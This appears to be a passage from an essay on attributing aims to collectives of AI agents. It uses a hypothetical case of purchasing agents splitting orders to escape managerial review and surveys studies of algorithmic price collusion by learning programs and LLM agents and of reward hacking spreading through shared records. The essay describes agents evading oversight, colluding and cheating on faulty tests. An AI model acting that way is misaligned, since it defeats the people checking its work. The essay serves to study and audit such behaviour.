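V stands for the variables in the detailed model and V* for those in the simple one. τ translates outcomes in the detailed model into outcomes in the simple one, and ω does the same for interventions. An intervention changes one part of the system, such as the threshold, and lets everything else respond. The interventions considered also include making no change.

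Attributing an aim by prediction requires much more than a good fit with past records. If the firm kept the same threshold and the same slow manager all year, the log might fit "the group wants to avoid review" and "the group wants fast deliveries" equally well. Telling them apart would require a change, such as faster approval.

### When a whole pursues what its parts do not

Jørgensen and colleagues use the framework to explain actor-critic systems, a common design in reinforcement learning. An actor chooses actions, and a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor tries to get a high prediction from the critic, and the critic tries to predict accurately. Neither tries to get the reward itself, yet the system as a whole seems to pursue it.

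Suppose such a system has to choose between a whole order and a split one, and that late deliveries sometimes earn a reward too. In the single-step version that Jørgensen and colleagues analyse, an accurate critic's prediction would be:

Q(a) = r₀ × (1 − s) + r₁ × s

Here s is the chance that order type a arrives by Friday, r₁ is the chance of a reward if it does, and r₀ is the chance of a reward if it does not. Let r₁ be 0.8 and r₀ be 0.1:

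- Whole orders arrive by Friday 20% of the time, so Q = 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.24.
- Split orders arrive by Friday 90% of the time, so Q = 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.73.

The actor therefore splits the order. If suppliers change their methods and split orders arrive by Friday only 10% of the time, Q for splitting falls to 0.17, and the actor goes back to whole orders. A single agent that wanted only the reward would compare the same numbers and make the same choices. Jørgensen and colleagues prove this for all values of r and s, so the model with one reward-seeking agent is a valid abstraction.

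Their proof also resolves a puzzle about incentives. A standard test, applied separately to the actor and the critic, suggests that neither has an incentive to manipulate the state of the world (here, the delivery date), yet the incentive is obvious in the simple model. An auditor who examined only the aim of each part could therefore miss the aim of the whole.

But the simple model has no critic, so it cannot predict what happens if someone tampers with the critic. If a fault made the critic predict 0.9 for split orders no matter how late they arrived, the actor would keep splitting them and collect less reward. The system pursues reward only under the interventions that the proof covers. Likewise, a person may stop pursuing their aims after a head injury.

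Conversely, members can share a goal and still not form a single agent. Suppose two purchasing agents want the same thing and must choose between suppliers A and B. They save one day if both choose A, two days if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. If both now use A, neither gains by switching alone, so they may stay there. A single agent choosing for both would always pick B. Jørgensen and colleagues use a game with this structure to show that two agents that best-respond to a shared utility need not form a collective agent. If each agent instead assumed that the other would adapt to its choice, both would pick B, and the pair would count as a collective agent. So an auditor who finds the same goal in all 200 sets of instructions has not yet found a collective aim.

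### Treating countries as agents

To test whether the approach can work approximately, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with a total of 1,000 citizens. Each country votes on how much pollution, q, to allow. A citizen's utility is:

U = a × q − b × q² − d × Q²

Each citizen gains from pollution in her own country, with diminishing returns, and loses from Q, the total pollution from all five countries. The values of a, b and d vary between citizens. The interventions lower a, as a tax or a campaign against pollution might.

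The simple model ignores the citizens and gives each country a utility function of the same form. The researchers trained a neural network on 1,000 simulated interventions to predict how changes in citizens' preferences alter their country's preferences. They then tested it on 500 other interventions and compared its predictions with a baseline that always predicts no change.

| Voting rule | How a country decides | Error of the agent model | Error of the baseline | Difference |
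|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | Citizens report their preferences, payments make honesty worthwhile, and the country picks the level with the highest total utility | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median voting | The country adopts the median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | One citizen, drawn at random, decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves result is less surprising than the median voting result. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, a country maximises the sum of its citizens' utilities, and this sum has the same form as each citizen's utility, so the agent model is exactly right before any training. Median voting has no such guarantee, so its 88.6% is better evidence that the approach can work when the fit is only approximate.

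The agent model fails under the random dictator rule because it has to treat a changing set of dictators as a single agent. The dictators do pursue aims. Once chance has picked them, each country does exactly what its dictator wants, and an observer who knew who they were could predict pollution from their preferences. The same problem might arise with the purchasing agents if a different one wrote the template every morning.

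The baseline is also easy to beat. A neural network that predicted pollution directly from the interventions, without assuming that countries have aims, might have done as well as the agent model. The results therefore show that one can treat some voting countries as agents, but not that doing so predicts better than every alternative. Jørgensen and colleagues offer the simulation as a proof of concept and suggest that others could apply the framework to language-model agents, for example to check whether two AI debaters that should be opponents are colluding.

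### What the parts must be able to do

One of their results, Proposition 16, gives conditions under which a group cannot be a non-trivial agent:

1. The simple model is a valid abstraction, and for every intervention in it there is a corresponding intervention on the detailed system.
2. The simple model does not merge different observations on which the group's decision depends.
3. The policies of the parts that make up the group never change in response to circumstances.

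The proof starts with any two circumstances in the simple model. By condition 1, someone could bring about each of them in the detailed system. By condition 3, the parts follow the same policies in both, so they do the same things when they observe the same things. By condition 2, the simple model preserves those observations, so the group also acts the same way on the same observations. A non-trivial agent would have to act differently in at least two circumstances, so the group is not one.

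Condition 2 is needed because merging observations can make a group appear to respond to something when it doesn't. Suppose the agents run a fixed script that splits laptop orders and places furniture orders whole, while the simple model records both only as "large orders". In a quarter when departments mostly want laptops, 80% of large orders might be split, compared with 20% when they mostly want furniture. If the manager happened to be slow in the laptop quarter, the group would seem to be splitting orders to work around him.

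Jørgensen and colleagues do not discuss Elster, but their result brings back part of his demand for a mechanism, even though prediction was supposed to let an auditor ignore what happens among the agents. If their first two conditions hold and the group is a non-trivial agent, at least one member's policy must respond to circumstances. Anyone who says that the group aims to avoid review must therefore accept that facts such as the manager's threshold affect the agents' behaviour through some causal path, which could be retraining, copying from the shared record or one agent's reasoning. If the auditor can show that no such path exists, the claim is false, however well it fits the log.

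This is only part of what Elster demanded, because he wanted a pattern's *actual* effect to help maintain it. An agent can also change its policy because it reads about a new rule and anticipates the rule's effects. The auditor can accept that some path is at work without knowing which one, and Cohen said much the same about functional explanations.

The proposition also rules out less than it may seem to. A fixed program could look up the current threshold and cut every order to fit, so it would react to each change in the threshold while its policy stayed the same. If the model treats the threshold as something the program observes, the program counts as a trivial agent. A language model that is no longer being trained can likewise respond to almost anything it reads, so an auditor should not conclude that a group has no aim merely because nobody retrains its members.

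### Aims that fit anything

A common objection to the predictive approach is that one can find an aim to fit any behaviour. Dennett raises it himself with the example of a lectern, which we could treat as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay where it is. He answers that we already knew the lectern would not move and chose its beliefs and desires to match, so treating it as an agent gave us no new predictive power.

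The mathematical version of the lectern is an agent with a constant utility function. It values all outcomes equally, so whatever it does is rational. Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge that every decision counts as an agent's in this sense. Their definition of a non-trivial agent excludes things that never respond to circumstances, but it doesn't exclude every agent with a constant utility function. Suppose a faulty purchasing agent changes its order format with the phases of the moon. Its policy responds to circumstances, and if it has a constant utility function, every format is a best response. It therefore meets the definition without having any aim that would help us predict it.

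The remedy is to settle what the supposed agent wants before looking at what it does. Jørgensen and colleagues did something like this when they gave every country a utility function of the same form. An auditor who thinks the agents want to avoid review should predict what they would do under a new rule, and her prediction should differ from what she would expect if they only wanted fast deliveries. Otherwise she could explain any order after the fact, as Elster complained that Marxists could explain any tax.

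### Can anyone measure goal-directedness?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their main targets is a definition by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, on which a decision is goal-directed to the extent that we can predict it well by supposing that it optimises some utility function. The usual illustration is a mouse in a maze that may or may not want cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard vary the story:

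- The maze contains no cheese, so a mouse that is looking for cheese behaves just like one that is wandering about.
- A black hole replaces the cheese, and every route leads into it. Random steps then do as well as the best plan for getting there.
- The mouse runs to the cheese, but it may want that piece, any cheese, an end to its hunger, or to keep the cheese from somebody else.
- There are two mice. When one moves away from the cheese, the other has to guess whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse has to reason about the other's reasoning, and the calculations soon become unmanageable.

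The examples of the missing cheese and the black hole show that an aim cannot be detected in some surroundings, which seems a reason to change the surroundings. For instance, nobody could tell from watching the purchasing agents at a firm that reviews nothing whether they want to avoid review.

Deciding how finely to describe a goal is harder. No list of tests could separate "avoid this manager" from every similar aim, such as "avoid any human who takes longer than a day". The firm, however, only has to separate aims that would lead it to act differently. The difference between these two matters if the firm is about to replace the manager with a faster one, but it may not matter if the firm plans to add up the pieces of each order automatically.

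The voting simulation partly answers the problem of the two mice, because the simple model predicts what five countries do without tracking how 1,000 citizens respond to one another. The answer is only partial because the citizens have very simple preferences and the countries vote by known rules.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows how well a model fits a system, not what the system is like underneath. They are still open to using such measures as practical tools if people state the assumptions behind them. Dennett would presumably reply that a good fit *is* a fact about the system. Both sides allow an auditor to report that one model predicted the agents better than another, so their disagreement matters less to the firm than it first appears.

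They do not think looking inside a system solves the problem either, because different internal arrangements can serve the same goal. As evidence, they trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then tried to train a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned, but the classifier did no better than chance. The result is weak evidence about AI agents, though. On Butlin's account, a network that only sorts inputs has a function but no goal, so these networks may have had no goals to detect.

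### Past success and new circumstances

A model of the agents' aims might predict their behaviour perfectly for a year and then fail in a new, critical situation. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made this point about arguments that AI could cause human extinction, in a comment on *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021). The intentional stance may predict a system well in every situation we have observed, but none of those situations involved extinction. Shah said we need something else to justify expecting the same aim to guide the system in that case, such as details of how it works, trends in past results or an analysis of what its training favours.

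jbkjr replied that we can require a model of an agent's aims to predict new situations as well as old ones. To build one, we would want it to match the processes that actually produce the behaviour, so we would need assumptions about how the agent thinks and learns. On this view the intentional stance says what an agent is, while knowledge of the mechanism tells us how far to trust our predictions about it. Shah agreed.

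Accuracy under intervention helps, but it does not remove the difficulty. The 500 interventions that tested the voting model were new to the neural network, but they were still changes of the same kind, in how much citizens gain from pollution. We cannot tell from the results what would happen if two countries merged. A model that predicts the purchasing agents well at every threshold between $5,000 and $20,000 could likewise be wrong about what they would do if the firm abolished the shared record. If they split orders only because they copy the record, splitting should become less common. If one agent aims to avoid the manager, it will probably find another way to pass on its methods. To choose between these predictions, the auditor needs to know something about how the agents influence one another.

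### Representations and unity of purpose

Another objection is that an aim must be something real inside the system, not just a convenient description of its behaviour. In *Representation and Agency*, the philosopher Nicholas Shea (2026) calls a system "outcome-directed" if the evidence for its aim is purely behavioural, and reserves "goal-directed" for systems whose behaviour is guided by real internal representations. He mainly argues that anyone who defines agency by internal representations must also require some coherence between them. He does not argue that only goal-directed systems are agents.

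Shea gives the example of a person at a buffet who wants both food and the respect of his friends. Unless he weighs these goals fairly consistently, his actions will keep undoing each other. An account based on behaviour already includes some coherence, since we cannot predict a system from its aims if it constantly works against them. Shea thinks an account based on internal representations has to add coherence as an extra requirement.

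The requirement seems especially important for collectives. Suppose that half the purchasing agents split large orders to speed up delivery, while the other half merge small orders to save on shipping. An auditor might find a clear goal in each agent's notes, but neither goal would be the group's aim, because the two halves would keep undoing each other's work.

Internal evidence can also correct a reading of behaviour. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, point out that an agent may fail because it lacks the ability rather than the goal, and that an agent with a misaligned goal may behave well when that suits it. They had a language model find its way to a goal square in grids full of walls. When a grid also contained a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of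 its wrong moves were towards the key, so somebody who saw only the moves might have concluded that the model wanted keys.

Arghal and colleagues also trained small classifiers to read the model's internal activity. From this activity they recovered a rough map of the grid, including the positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with the map. These findings are better evidence than the moves alone that the model was using information about the goal. They do not establish what the model's aim was, because any system that navigates a grid has to represent things it is not trying to reach, such as walls.

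Dennett thinks we can infer a good deal about what is inside a system from its behaviour. The mechanism of a simple thermostat could equally control the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so there is little reason to say that it represents temperature. The mechanism would suit fewer other jobs as we added to it, for example with an eye that recognises shivering people, the information that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy its own fuel. By the same reasoning, if the purchasing agents escaped review in many different ways and under many different rules, something among them would probably be keeping track of review.

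An auditor may be able to find the mechanism in a collective without reading any model's internal activity, because agents that coordinate often have to exchange messages or leave records. The list of held orders is one such record, and anyone at the firm can open it. But the auditor can't conclude from the list alone that the group aims to avoid the manager, because the agents might use it only to tell departments about delays.

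## Tests that separate a collective aim from its rivals

An auditor who finds the list of held orders can test what it does by tampering with it. If she adds an order that never went to the manager, and other agents then delete the template for that order, the list helps to steer them. Until she finds the list, she needs tests that don't depend on knowing the mechanism. To design them, she has to know what else could make 200 agents look as if they shared an aim.

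### The rival explanations

There are at least six rivals to the claim that the group aims to escape review:

- A habit of the base model. All the agents run on one language model, which may have preferred small orders before the firm installed it. An agent working alone should then split orders as often as the rest, from its first day. A steady habit would not explain why splitting grew over several months, though an update to the model might.
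- A common instruction. If the shared instructions tell the agents to get goods quickly, each may work out for itself that small orders avoid a wait. Splitting should then depend on how long the wait is, and a change to the instructions should affect all the agents at once.
- A by-product of selection for something else. The agents copy fast orders, and split orders are fast because suppliers ship small ones sooner. Splitting should spread wherever agents copy by speed, even if the manager is quick.
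- Imitation. Agents may copy split orders for reasons that have nothing to do with results, perhaps because the entries are shorter and easier to reuse. Splitting should spread as long as agents can see one another's orders.
- Drift. The agents have no preference and splitting spread by luck. If the firm reran the same history many times, the results should scatter.
- A hidden goal-holder. One agent wants to keep orders away from the manager and supplies the others with templates. The splitting, or at least the invention of new workarounds, should depend on that agent.

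A harmful function is another rival explanation, and probably the hardest to distinguish from an aim. If order splitting has such a function, agents copy it because split orders skip the manager's queue. Splitting should then spread only where agents copy whichever method is fastest and the manager is slow.

### Crossing copying with review speed

The firm could start 100 copies of the collective from the week when 20 of the 200 agents split their orders, and run each copy for 13 weeks. In half the copies, the search tool shows each agent the five fastest recent orders. In the rest, it shows five orders drawn at random and hides their delivery times. The agents may copy any of these orders or write their own.

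The firm also varies the speed of review. In half of the copies with each kind of search tool, a stand-in for the manager takes three days to approve an order of $10,000 or more. In the other half, he approves it at once, as the software does with small orders. This makes four conditions of 25 copies each. The stand-in should approve everything, because agents would have another reason to avoid a manager who sometimes refused. The agents' instructions should give the true waiting time, so that an agent that plans ahead has the right information.

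Unlike in the earlier reruns, splitting always escapes review here, but in half of the copies this saves no time. The explanations predict the following changes in the average number of agents that split orders:

| Explanation | Copy the fastest, slow review | Copy the fastest, instant review | Copy at random, slow review | Copy at random, instant review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-model habit | Steady | Steady | Steady | Steady |
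| Common instruction to be quick | Rises | Falls | Rises | Falls |
| By-product (suppliers ship small orders sooner) | Rises | Rises | Steady | Steady |
| Harmful function (split orders skip the queue) | Rises | Steady | Steady | Steady |
| Imitation regardless of results | Rises | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Drift | Steady, but copies scatter | Steady, but copies scatter | Steady, but copies scatter | Steady, but copies scatter |
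| Hidden goal-holder that wants to escape review | Rises | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Collective aim of escaping review | Rises | Rises | Rises | Rises |

Luck should rarely be mistaken for a copying advantage. Over 13 weeks, luck would typically move the average across 25 copies by only about 3, while the copying advantage of 1.2 from the earlier calculation would raise it from 20 to about 109.

The experiment can also detect a mixture of causes. Suppose that skipping the queue and quicker shipping each make an agent 1.2 times as likely to copy a split order, and that the two advantages multiply. In copies that show agents the fastest orders, the average number of agents splitting orders would reach about 185 with slow review and 109 with instant review. In copies that show random orders, it would stay near 20 at either review speed. The auditor could conclude that escaping review helps splitting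 spread, but that more than half the agents would split orders even without that advantage.

Instant review is the most informative condition for detecting an aim, because it rules out hurry as a reason to avoid the manager. If splitting rises in all four conditions, the auditor can narrow the explanations to imitation, a hidden goal-holder and a collective aim, but can't yet tell which is right. The rise may be steepest where review is slow and the tool shows the fastest orders, since agents there see mostly split orders, but that would be true under all three explanations.

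### Blocking, replacing and removing

To separate these explanations, the firm can have the software reject any order that looks like part of a larger request. It should do this in the copies with instant review, and leave open a detour that is slower than going to the manager, such as a leasing contract that never needs approval but takes a week to arrange. Imitators may pick up some other convenient format, but they have no reason to choose one that escapes review. If the agents start leasing despite the week's wait, their choice is hard to explain unless they are giving up speed to escape review. The auditor would still have to check the old record for leases that the agents could be copying.

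The firm can also replace the agents one at a time, each with a fresh copy of the same model with the same job but blank notes. If the workarounds stop when a particular agent is replaced, that agent was probably the goal-holder. Instead of trying all 200 separately, the firm can rerun the collective with half of the agents replaced, see which half the workarounds depend on, and repeat the process within that half, which would find a single goal-holder in eight rounds. This fails if two agents have the same goal and either can keep the workarounds going alone, because replacing one of them changes nothing. There are 19,900 possible pairs, so the firm could hardly test them all.

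Replacing agents should affect a collective aim differently. If the group steers by the list of held orders, a new agent with the same tidying job would delete the same templates, so the group would keep avoiding the manager even after the firm had replaced all 200 agents. Removing the tidying job would stop the avoidance.

Removing the shared record is the crudest of the three interventions. If splitting stops spreading, the auditor can set aside explanations in which each agent acts alone, such as a base-model habit. A hidden goal-holder might switch to private messages. But the result is little evidence for or against a collective aim, because the record may contain the list that the group steers by. Removing a thermostat's thermometer also stops it from controlling the temperature, but that doesn't show it never did. Agents also use the record to learn which suppliers are reliable, so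 the firm should remove only the order formats.

### Results that would refute a collective aim

Some results would count heavily against the claim that the group aims to escape review:

- Splitting dies out when review is instant, although it would still keep orders away from the manager.
- After the firm blocks splitting, the agents send large orders to the manager, although they know about the leasing route and are able to use it.
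- The workarounds end for good when the firm replaces one agent, in which case the aim was that agent's.
- An agent working alone, with no record and no colleagues, looks for ways round the manager just as persistently.

Testing an agent alone is an important check because the base model can give each agent an aim as well as a habit. If the model aims to avoid oversight, each of the firm's 200 agents has that aim individually. Splitting would then rise in all four conditions, new routes would appear after a block, and fresh copies of the same model would behave as before. The agents' individual aims would be enough to explain these results, even though they look like signs of a collective aim. Replacing some of the agents with another company's model would be a further check.

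The design cannot settle every case. If the agents don't find the leasing route, that means little unless the firm has first confirmed that they can arrange a lease when asked. A goal-holder that recognises the stand-in manager might send him every order until the experiment ends. If several agents privately hold the same aim while the listing and tidying also steer the group, the auditor may find that no single change makes a difference. She could then say that something in the collective aims to escape review, but not whether it is the group or some of its members.

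### The forced price cut

Economists have faced a similar problem with pricing software. When two sellers both charge high prices, each may keep its price high because it expects the other to retaliate against a cut, or both may have failed to notice that a cut would be profitable. Both explanations can produce the same prices.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, devised a test using a simulated market with two sellers, each run by a simple reinforcement-learning program. Each program could choose among 15 prices and remember only the last price each seller had charged, so each had 15 × 15 = 225 situations to learn about. The programs learned by trial and error, often over hundreds of thousands of periods, without communicating or being told to cooperate. Each unit cost 1 to make, the competitive price was about 1.47,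 and a monopolist that owned both sellers would have charged about 1.92.

They measured the outcome by the sellers' profit gain:

Δ = (π − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ)

Here π is the average profit per seller, πᴺ is the profit under competition and πᴹ is the profit under monopoly, so Δ is 0 for full competition and 1 for a perfect cartel. Δ was between 0.7 and 0.9 across a wide range of learning settings.

Calvano and colleagues did not treat these profits as proof of collusion. An earlier experiment by Waltman and Kaymak had found that programs restricted output, which raises prices, even when they had no memory and gave no weight to future profits. Such programs cannot punish a rival or be deterred by punishment, so their high prices looked more like a failure to learn than like collusion.

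The researchers therefore waited until the programs had settled, forced one to cut its price for a single period, and let the other respond as it had learned to. The other program cut its price too, and both prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven periods. When both had been charging 1.78, for example, the other program dropped its price to about 1.54, however deep the forced cut had been. The program forced to cut its price typically lost 3–4% of its discounted profits, and the cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

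Comparisons with more limited programs gave similar support. Programs without memory earned little more than competitive profits. When the researchers made the programs less patient, by lowering the weight on each following period's profit from 0.95 to 0.35, the profit gain fell from over 80% to 16%. High prices seemed to depend on memory and patience, both of which punishment requires.

### Language models as sellers

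In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put GPT-4 agents into the same kind of market. Each agent saw up to 100 periods of prices, along with the plans and insights it had written in the previous period. The researchers compared two instructions that both asked for the highest long-run profit. One added a warning against actions that undermine profitability, and the other added a note that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Prices exceeded the competitive level under both, but the warning led to much higher prices and near-monopoly profits. A shared instruction can therefore strongly affect a pattern that looks like an agreement, even if the instruction doesn't mention one. The tendency persisted when the researchers repeated the high-price version with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, with an average price of 1.79.

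The researchers also tested whether the agents' notes affected the prices they set. They rewound each run to an early period, replaced one agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and asked that agent for a price again. Over 3,024 trials, this raised the price by 0.039 on average, or about 5% of a monopolist's markup. Sentences that recommended undercutting lowered it by almost the same amount. This is better evidence than the notes alone. An auditor could run the same test on a purchasing agent by deleting a remark about the manager and checking whether the agent still splits the order.

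The evidence that these agents punish one another is weaker. Fish and colleagues found that agents tended to follow their competitor's price changes, but even under the instruction that produced higher prices, a competitor's cut of 0.10 was associated with a cut of only about 0.01 by the agent in the next period. They also found that a GPT-4 agent with no competitor reached the monopoly price in all 12 runs when it could keep its notes, but in only 6 of 12 when the researchers erased them. Erasing an agent's records can leave it with the same goal but unable to pursue it.

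In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) found the same effect of wording with DeepSeek-V3.1, though at lower prices. A warning in the instructions reduced prices, but not always to the competitive level. Charging the sellers expected damages for high prices worked better, and adding a third seller that priced at random worked best.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) gives an example of a base-model habit. Lee ran markets of four sellers with inexpensive models from four companies, in which the monopoly price was 2.05. In the opening period, before any seller had seen a rival's price, all 220 sellers that used Gemini charged exactly 3.00 and all 220 that used Claude charged exactly 2.50. Each Gemini seller would therefore have charged 3.00 without an agreement, although someone who saw four of them at that price might suspect one. In 4 of the 20 markets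 with only Gemini sellers, the price stayed at 3.00, which was so high that each seller earned less than half of its competitive profit. Yet the agents described a stable cooperative equilibrium in their notes.

High prices also lasted in Lee's markets with little punishment. Markets of Claude sellers captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring, and markets of Gemini sellers captured 72%. But after period 30, when a rival newly undercut them, Claude sellers cut their own price in the next period only 18% of the time and Gemini sellers 22%. Both had responded to about half of such cuts in the first 30 periods, so early retaliation may have discouraged later attempts. In markets of GPT sellers, prices drifted to an average of 2.62 and never settled, which hurt customers without earning the sellers a cartel's profits.

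Other experiments resemble replacing a member or removing the record. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found that two patient DeepSeek-R1 agents charged about 22% more than the competitive price. The figure fell to 10% when one agent was short-sighted, and to 7% when one had less access to data about its competitor's prices. This fits a theory in which collusion requires sellers to be able to detect and punish price cuts, but Keppo and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not identify the mechanism.

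Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, likewise found different prices when sellers saw different information. Agents that set a price every period from a raw history of the market, including rivals' prices, could keep prices high. Agents that worked from summaries of their own profits, and only occasionally chose a range of prices to draw from, moved towards competition. Because the two groups differed in several ways, the comparison cannot show that the history alone made the difference. The purchasing firm would have the same problem if it replaced the whole shared record at once.

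### Was it punishment?

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) repeated the original test, in which one seller is forced to cut its price. They trained 1,024 pairs of sellers in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used, then switched off learning before forcing the cut. The main result held up. The other seller cut its price in 1,013 pairs, prices returned to their old pattern in 1,006, and the forced cut was unprofitable in 92%.

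They then forced one seller to *raise* its price to the monopoly level. The other seller responded much as it had to a cut. It dropped its price below the old level in 960 pairs, and then both sellers returned to that level. Epivent and Lambin had already found this in the same market. A punishment rule could in principle react to any departure from the usual price, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso concede, but it is odd to punish a rival for making the market more profitable.

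The return to high prices is also poor evidence of punishment, because sellers often return to their old prices even without training. Once learning stops, each seller's next price depends only on the last two prices, so the market must eventually repeat itself. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs, all 225 possible starting points led to the same price or cycle of prices, so these pairs would return there after any disturbance. Training clearly made a return more likely, but even sellers with randomly generated rules returned to their old prices 70.4% of the time, compared with 99.2% for the trained pairs.

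The most damaging result comes from Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, who calculated the best plan for each seller, given how its partner would respond at every step. On average this plan earned 17.5% more than carrying on as before. The partner's response deterred a clumsy one-period cut but not a well-planned series of price changes. They conclude that prices stay high because neither seller tries the changes that would earn it more. If so, the sellers are failing to optimise, which the forced cut seemed to have ruled out.

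Calvano and colleagues argued that prices did not return to their old level merely mechanically. After a small forced cut, both sellers set prices even lower than the cut price before raising them again, which makes sense as punishment but would be strange in a system that simply settles back. The response to a forced *rise* weakens this argument, because prices then also fell below their old level before recovering, although neither seller had undercut the other.

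When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched sellers that had trained in different pairs, an index of prices (0 for competitive, 1 for monopoly) fell from 0.669 to 0.134. The high prices therefore depended on each seller staying with the partner it had trained with. This does not show that the pair had an aim, because two people who have learned to dance together may also stumble with new partners, whether or not they are trying to achieve anything.

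Other researchers also doubt that high prices imply punishment. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, accept that learning programs sometimes reach high prices where collusion is impossible by design. Xavier Lambin argues that the high prices come from programs learning at the same time, and that the apparent punishments are spurious. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) says high prices can come from either learned tit-for-tat or statistical mistakes. Researchers also dispute what to call high prices that very simple strategies can sustain without threats. *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'* (2026) denies that one such case is collusion, because only one of the two sellers behaves uncompetitively. An auditor would want to make the same distinction before blaming a group for what one member does.

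Programs can still learn to punish. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used a different learning method and found that in 36% of simulations, learned punishments made one-period price cuts unprofitable. In the remaining simulations with high prices, a cut typically gained only hundredths of a percent, so a seller would have learned little from trying one. But this test covers only one-period cuts, and the pairs that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso studied mostly passed a similar test even though larger gains were available.

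Forcing one seller to cut its price can show how the other seller would respond and whether the cut would have been profitable, which high prices alone cannot show. It does not establish why the other seller responds that way. Elster's objection applies here too, since someone would still have to show that the sellers acquired or kept the response because it makes price cuts unprofitable.

The auditor could adapt the test to the purchasing agents by forcing one of them to send a whole $36,000 order to the manager. If other agents delete its template and put back one that splits the order, they may be correcting a departure from their aim. She should then force a change unrelated to review, such as a new layout for a $2,000 order. If they undo that as well, they may just be restoring the format they are used to.

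## What experiments and incidents show about groups of AI agents

The purchasing agents are hypothetical, but researchers have watched real AI agents copy one another's cheating, and in July 2026 hundreds of agents broke into a company together. As with order-splitting, neither harm alone nor a feedback loop would show that the group in either case wanted what it did.

### Cheating on a faulty test

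*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem and a file of tests for its code, including one faulty test. If the problem were to add two numbers, for example, the faulty test might expect 2 + 2 to give 5, so every correct program would fail it. Vaid instructed the agents not to get round the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code that failed the test, while a cheating agent might write a program that returned 5 when given 2 and 2.

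When Vaid had agents work alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record, which listed each teammate's code from the previous round and labelled it "accepted" if it had passed the tests. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated (133 of 408).

The first cheats came from a shared instruction that affected each agent separately, so they need no collective explanation. The team instructions included a sentence saying that code would count as accepted if it passed the visible tests. When single agents received this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When team agents with an empty record did not receive it, 4 of 68 cheated.

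The later rounds are different. Once an accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of agents that saw only honest work. This comparison may exaggerate the influence of the record, because the teams had produced the records themselves. Some problems are probably easier to cheat on than others, and a team with such a problem would both see more cheats and commit more. Another experiment avoided this difficulty by planting the cheats:

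| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

A single example of an accepted cheat still made a large difference, but not to Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see one. An auditor who knew only that the agents shared a record could not have predicted whether cheating would spread through it.

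These experiments come close to what Elster asked for. The cheat's effect is to pass a check that it should fail, and other agents learn this from the label. Vaid changed the label but not the code, so agents saw the same pattern with a different effect. The odds that an agent would cheat were about 22 times higher when the cheat was labelled "accepted" than when it was labelled as rejected, had no label, or came with a note that an audit had reversed its acceptance. Adding the note about the audit reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

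These teams have a feedback loop. When a cheat passes the check, the pass is recorded, and more agents cheat as a result. Cheating spreads at least partly because it gets past the check, so getting past the check is a harmful function of cheating.

### Why agents copied rejected cheats

Most agents copied the cheat even when the record labelled it "rejected". This looks like imitation regardless of results, which is one of the rival explanations to a collective aim. The experiments do rule out reward through training, because the models' weights were fixed and cheating could spread only through what the agents read.

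But a rejected cheat could still work. Every agent could run the visible tests before submitting, so an agent that tried a rejected cheat would have seen it pass the faulty test, which no correct program could pass. If the agent wanted to pass the tests, it had a reason to use the cheat despite the label. To isolate imitation, researchers would have to plant a cheat that both breaks the rules and fails the test. If agents copied that cheat, they would be copying regardless of results.

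Vaid considers two explanations, that an accepted cheat gives agents permission to cheat and that any cheat shows them how. There is some evidence for each. Agents that copied accepted cheats often mentioned the acceptance in their reasoning, though such reasoning can omit the real causes of a model's behaviour. In a small open model, a probe of internal activity measured how strongly the model registered that cheating was allowed, from 0 for an agent working alone to 1 for an agent told that cheating was allowed. The average was 0.49 when agents saw an accepted cheat and 0.35 when they saw the same cheat unlabelled, but the margins of error overlap.

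One experiment suggests that agents cheat more when they learn a method. When agents working alone saw a working cheat as a code snippet with no author, the number who cheated rose from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. Another result fits neither learning a method nor seeing approval very well as an explanation. Among agents who saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14% cheated, compared with none of those who saw an empty record. They had no cheat to imitate and no sign of approval, but they could see that honest work did not pass.

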